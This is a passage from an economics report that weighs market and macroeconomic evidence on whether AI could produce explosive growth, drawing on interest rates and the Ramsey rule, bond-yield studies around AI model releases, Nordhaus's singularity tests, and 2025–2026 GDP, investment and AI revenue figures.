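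This could happen quickly in software, finance or other office work, where a new company needs little equipment. A company that makes steel or builds houses would still need land, permits, machinery and power, however capable its managers were. McCluskey's argument is a good reason for economists to shorten their estimates of adoption times, but growth of 32 percent a year would also require robots and factories to multiply faster than they have in any large economy.

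## Do markets or current growth figures show an acceleration?

Investors have money at stake in long-run growth, so their expectations are a useful check on the surveys. In late 2026, US real interest rates are near their highest level in more than two decades, but still far below where they would be if a boom were widely expected. The US economy is growing by about 2 percent a year, helped by heavy spending on data centres.

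### Interest rates as a forecast of growth

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and some will want to borrow against their future income. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates rise. Economists express this in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γ g

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. ρ is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting a year. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer, and is the same quantity as η in Korinek and Suh's model. Economists usually put γ between 0.5 and 5. The table sets ρ at 1 percent.

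| γ | Real interest rate at 2% growth | At 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 16% |
| 1 | 3% | 31% |
| 2 | 5% | 61% |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this rule to look for signs that investors expect transformative AI. They point out that a risk of human extinction would also raise interest rates, because it too discourages saving. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect a boom or fear extinction, while low rates are evidence against both. Share prices are harder to interpret, because a boom would raise future profits but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today.

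The link between growth and interest rates also appears in past data. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, which pay a real return directly, and forecasts of inflation and growth from 89 countries. When forecasters expected faster growth, real rates tended to be higher, and higher 10-year rates tended to precede faster growth. Earlier studies had often found a weak or negative link, partly because they estimated expected inflation from past inflation. But no country in the data was growing at close to 30 percent a year, so the evidence covers only a small part of the range of growth rates considered here.

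### How much would a possible boom raise rates?

The rule above assumes that growth is certain. If a boom is possible but not certain, interest rates rise much less, because savers give the most weight to the case where it doesn't happen and they still need the money.

The next table uses a γ of 1 and a ρ of 1 percent. Growth is 2 percent a year until the boom begins, then 30 percent a year for ten years.

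| Chance of the boom | 10-year real rate, if it would begin in 5 years | 30-year real rate, if it would begin in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 16.3% | 11.7% |

If investors were confident that a boom was coming, the effect on interest rates would be obvious. A 10 percent chance of a boom in the 2040s would raise rates by less than half a percentage point, which many other factors could hide. Interest rates are therefore good evidence about whether investors expect a boom soon, but poor evidence about Davidson's estimate of a 30 percent chance of one by 2100, especially since a 30-year bond covers less than half of that period.

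Halperin makes a similar distinction in the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March. He thinks interest rates show that investors do not expect 30 percent growth in the next five or ten years, and perhaps not in the next twenty. He considers a rapid acceleration possible in the longer run, and says that even 5 percent growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

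### Real yields in late 2026

The best measure of US real rates is the yield on Treasury inflation-protected securities (TIPS), government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. The 10-year yield averaged 2.04 percent in May 2026 and 2.64 percent in September, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reports a yield of 2.91 percent on 2 December. Buyers at a November auction got the highest real yield on 10-year bonds since July 2002, according to the German finance-site article *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

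These yields are close to those in the table's no-boom row. There is no sign of a later boom either. *US-Anleihen* (2026), from the same site, gives yields of 2.78 percent for 10 years and 3.19 percent for 30 years on 23 November. Together they imply a rate of roughly 3.4 percent for 2036 to 2056. With γ at 1, the Ramsey rule converts that rate to growth of 2.4 percent a year.

The rise over the past year could still reflect a slightly higher chance of a boom. The 30-year yield was 2.75 percent when Halperin recorded the podcast, so it rose by 0.44 percentage points in eight months. In the table's example, a new 13 percent chance of a boom in the 2040s would raise it by the same amount. *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) shows that the rise in 10-year yields between late February and September was mostly in real rates, so higher expected inflation does not explain most of it.

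Several forces other than expected AI growth push up long-term interest rates. Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its interest rate in September for the first time in three years, after war with Iran and new tariffs pushed up prices. By late November, traders put the chance of another rise in December at about 95 percent. Government borrowing also competes for savings, and investors usually want extra return for tying up their money for decades.

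AI companies are large borrowers. Halperin cites a Meta bond of about $27 billion and thinks borrowing for data centres has probably already raised interest rates. Such borrowing would raise rates even if the data centres turned out to be a bad investment.

### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out?

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tried to separate AI from these other forces by looking at short periods around major model releases. They chose 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors took each release as a sign of faster growth, the Ramsey rule implies that yields should have risen.

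Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access.

To see whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. If releases had no effect, a fall as large as the one within 15 trading days of a release would occur about 4 percent of the time. Over a window twice as long, the figure was 13 percent, too high to rule out chance.

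Separating good news from bad makes the result clearer. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the expected arrival date of general AI moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the date moved closer. Dropping any single release made little difference, but the result lost statistical significance without certain pairs or trios.

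Taken literally, the standard theory implies that the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, with γ at 2, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these effects would total 1.5 and 2.9 points. Both totals are hard to believe, because the first is most of a typical growth forecast of about 2 percent, and the second is larger than the 10-year real yield in late 2025, about 1.8 percent.

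Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations and conclude only that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. That reading is reasonable, but a fall in yields doesn't show whether investors expect more growth or less.

### Why the signal could fail

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. Shareholders receive most of the gains. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds own few shares and may lose wages, so they save more, which lowers the rate.

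Andrews and Farboodi discuss a related explanation, in which AI makes wealthy people richer and they save much of the gain. Another explanation is that faster growth would make the US government more likely to repay its debts, as Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. But the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

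*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This would fit Maresca's account if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but it could also reflect other differences between the companies.

Chow and colleagues also acknowledge exceptions. If people care mainly about how much they have relative to others, a boom that enriches everyone gives them no reason to save less. If AI keeps inventing products that people badly want, an extra dollar stays valuable however rich they become. Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people save more to protect against a bad outcome.

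Investors could also be wrong. In their original 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. Someone who expects a boom could bet on higher interest rates, but they might wait decades for the payoff and would receive the money when they needed it least. These drawbacks weaken the usual argument that well-informed traders correct mispriced bonds.

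Investors have misjudged a technology boom before. The 10-year TIPS yield reached its record of 4.41 percent in January 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, and US growth then slowed. Today's yield is well below that record.

### Nordhaus's tests

Interest rates depend on what people expect. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, looked instead for signs that computers and AI were already starting to drive the economy towards ever faster growth.

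As in the models of automation, the answer depends on substitution, in this case between information technology and other inputs. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online summary of the paper, describes six of his tests.

| Measure | What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | It speeds up | It was slowing |
| Capital's share of income | It approaches 100% | It was rising, but slowly |
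| Price of capital goods | It falls rapidly | It was falling slowly, except for computers |
| Capital relative to output | It rises | It was falling slightly |
| Information technology's share of capital | It approaches 100% | It was rising, but slowly |
| Wage growth | It speeds up | It was slowing |

A seventh test is that consumers should spend a growing share of their income on information goods as these become cheaper, but they did not. Only two of the seven tests, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital, pointed towards a singularity, and at the rates Nordhaus measured, the singularity would be more than 100 years away on both. He had already concluded in a 2015 version that the singularity was not near.

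The tests are a good way to check claims that an acceleration has already begun. They are less useful for predicting when one might start, because they extend past trends, and AI able to replace most workers would break those trends. All the data also predate ChatGPT.

US corporate earnings grew by 23 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while GDP before adjusting for inflation grew by 6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). Earnings therefore rose from about 11.5 to 13.4 percent of GDP in one year. If capital's whole share of income kept rising that fast, it would approach 100 percent within decades. But profits are only part of capital's income, and they often jump for a year or two and then fall back.

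### Growth in 2025 and 2026

The US economy grew by 2.1 percent in 2025, and in September 2026 the Federal Reserve forecast 2.3 percent for the year, according to MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026). The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts third-quarter growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter.

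An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year. The economy actually grew 1.1 percent over the three months, whereas growth of 30 percent a year would require 6.8 percent every quarter. Growth also varies a lot from quarter to quarter. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows growth of 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth. Over the four quarters to September 2026, growth averaged only about 2.2 percent.

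Revisions to growth figures can be as large as the effects economists are looking for. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent, 0.7 points below the current figure. The bureau's first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 percent.

Building data centres clearly contributes to growth. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that, in the first estimate for the third quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 percent. Consumer spending also grew by 3.8 percent, so AI was not the only source of growth.

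The effect on GDP is smaller than the spending, because GDP counts only what a country produces. If a company spends $100 million on a US data centre, including $60 million on imported chips, the project adds $40 million to US GDP. Data centres can also displace other investment. Rainey reports that they displaced home building, which fell 3.3 percent, although Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes the fall to high mortgage rates.

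*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and expected to invest about twice as much in 2026. As a rough upper limit, the extra spending would add about 1.2 percentage points to growth in 2026 if it all went on American goods and services and displaced nothing. If half went on imports, it would add 0.6 points. Investment contributes to growth only while it is increasing, so spending would have to rise by a similar amount in 2027 to add as much again.

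The contribution from people using AI appears to be much smaller so far. Anthropic's economists estimated that AI was involved in about 1.4 percent of US work in mid-2026. With Acemoglu's figures for labour's share of costs and the saving per task, that gives

0.57 × 0.014 × 0.27 = 0.002

This is a total gain of 0.2 percent, or about 0.06 percentage points a year since ChatGPT appeared. The estimate leaves out free services and quality gains, and newer AI agents may save much more than the tools in Acemoglu's evidence. But even a gain five times as large would be hard to see in the national figures. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, finds recent productivity growth only slightly above its 2004 to 2019 trend. It says the excitement about productivity is based more on expectations than on hard data.

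### AI revenue and AI borrowing

Anthropic's revenue is already growing far faster than 30 percent a year. It was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's report on the company's securities filing.

At the third-quarter rate, the company's revenue comes to $68 billion a year, or about 0.2 percent of US GDP. Even the twelvefold rise could therefore have added at most 0.2 percentage points to US growth. It probably added much less, because some customers are abroad, others have switched from rival products, and part of the revenue pays for chips and electricity that GDP would count anyway.

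A small sector that grows fast can later become large enough to affect the whole economy. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47 percent from the second quarter to the third. At that pace, it would reach about $1.5 trillion a year by late 2028, or roughly 4 percent of US GDP. But revenue had risen by 144 percent in the previous quarter, so its growth is already slowing sharply. Successful new companies also often multiply their sales while the economy as a whole grows by 2 or 3 percent.

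Wachter and Wachter use investment to infer what technology companies expect. They argue that the companies are spending so much that they risk bankruptcy unless profits rise to match, and they calculate how large a boom would justify the spending. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* reports that in one of their model's more cautious scenarios, the AI sector grows from about 3 to 8 percent of GDP and adds about 5 percent to GDP by 2030. That is a little over 1 percentage point of growth a year, more than most task-based estimates by economists. Explosive growth occurs only in unlikely scenarios with further productivity booms. Interest rates rise only moderately, because people save more when the future is uncertain.

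In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned that borrowing to fund this AI investment was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and said some share prices still looked stretched.

Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker increases its own sales by investing in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. High investment is therefore weaker evidence of future growth than it looks, because companies and lenders may be relying on one another's optimism. If lenders pulled back, falling investment would reduce GDP growth even if AI kept improving.
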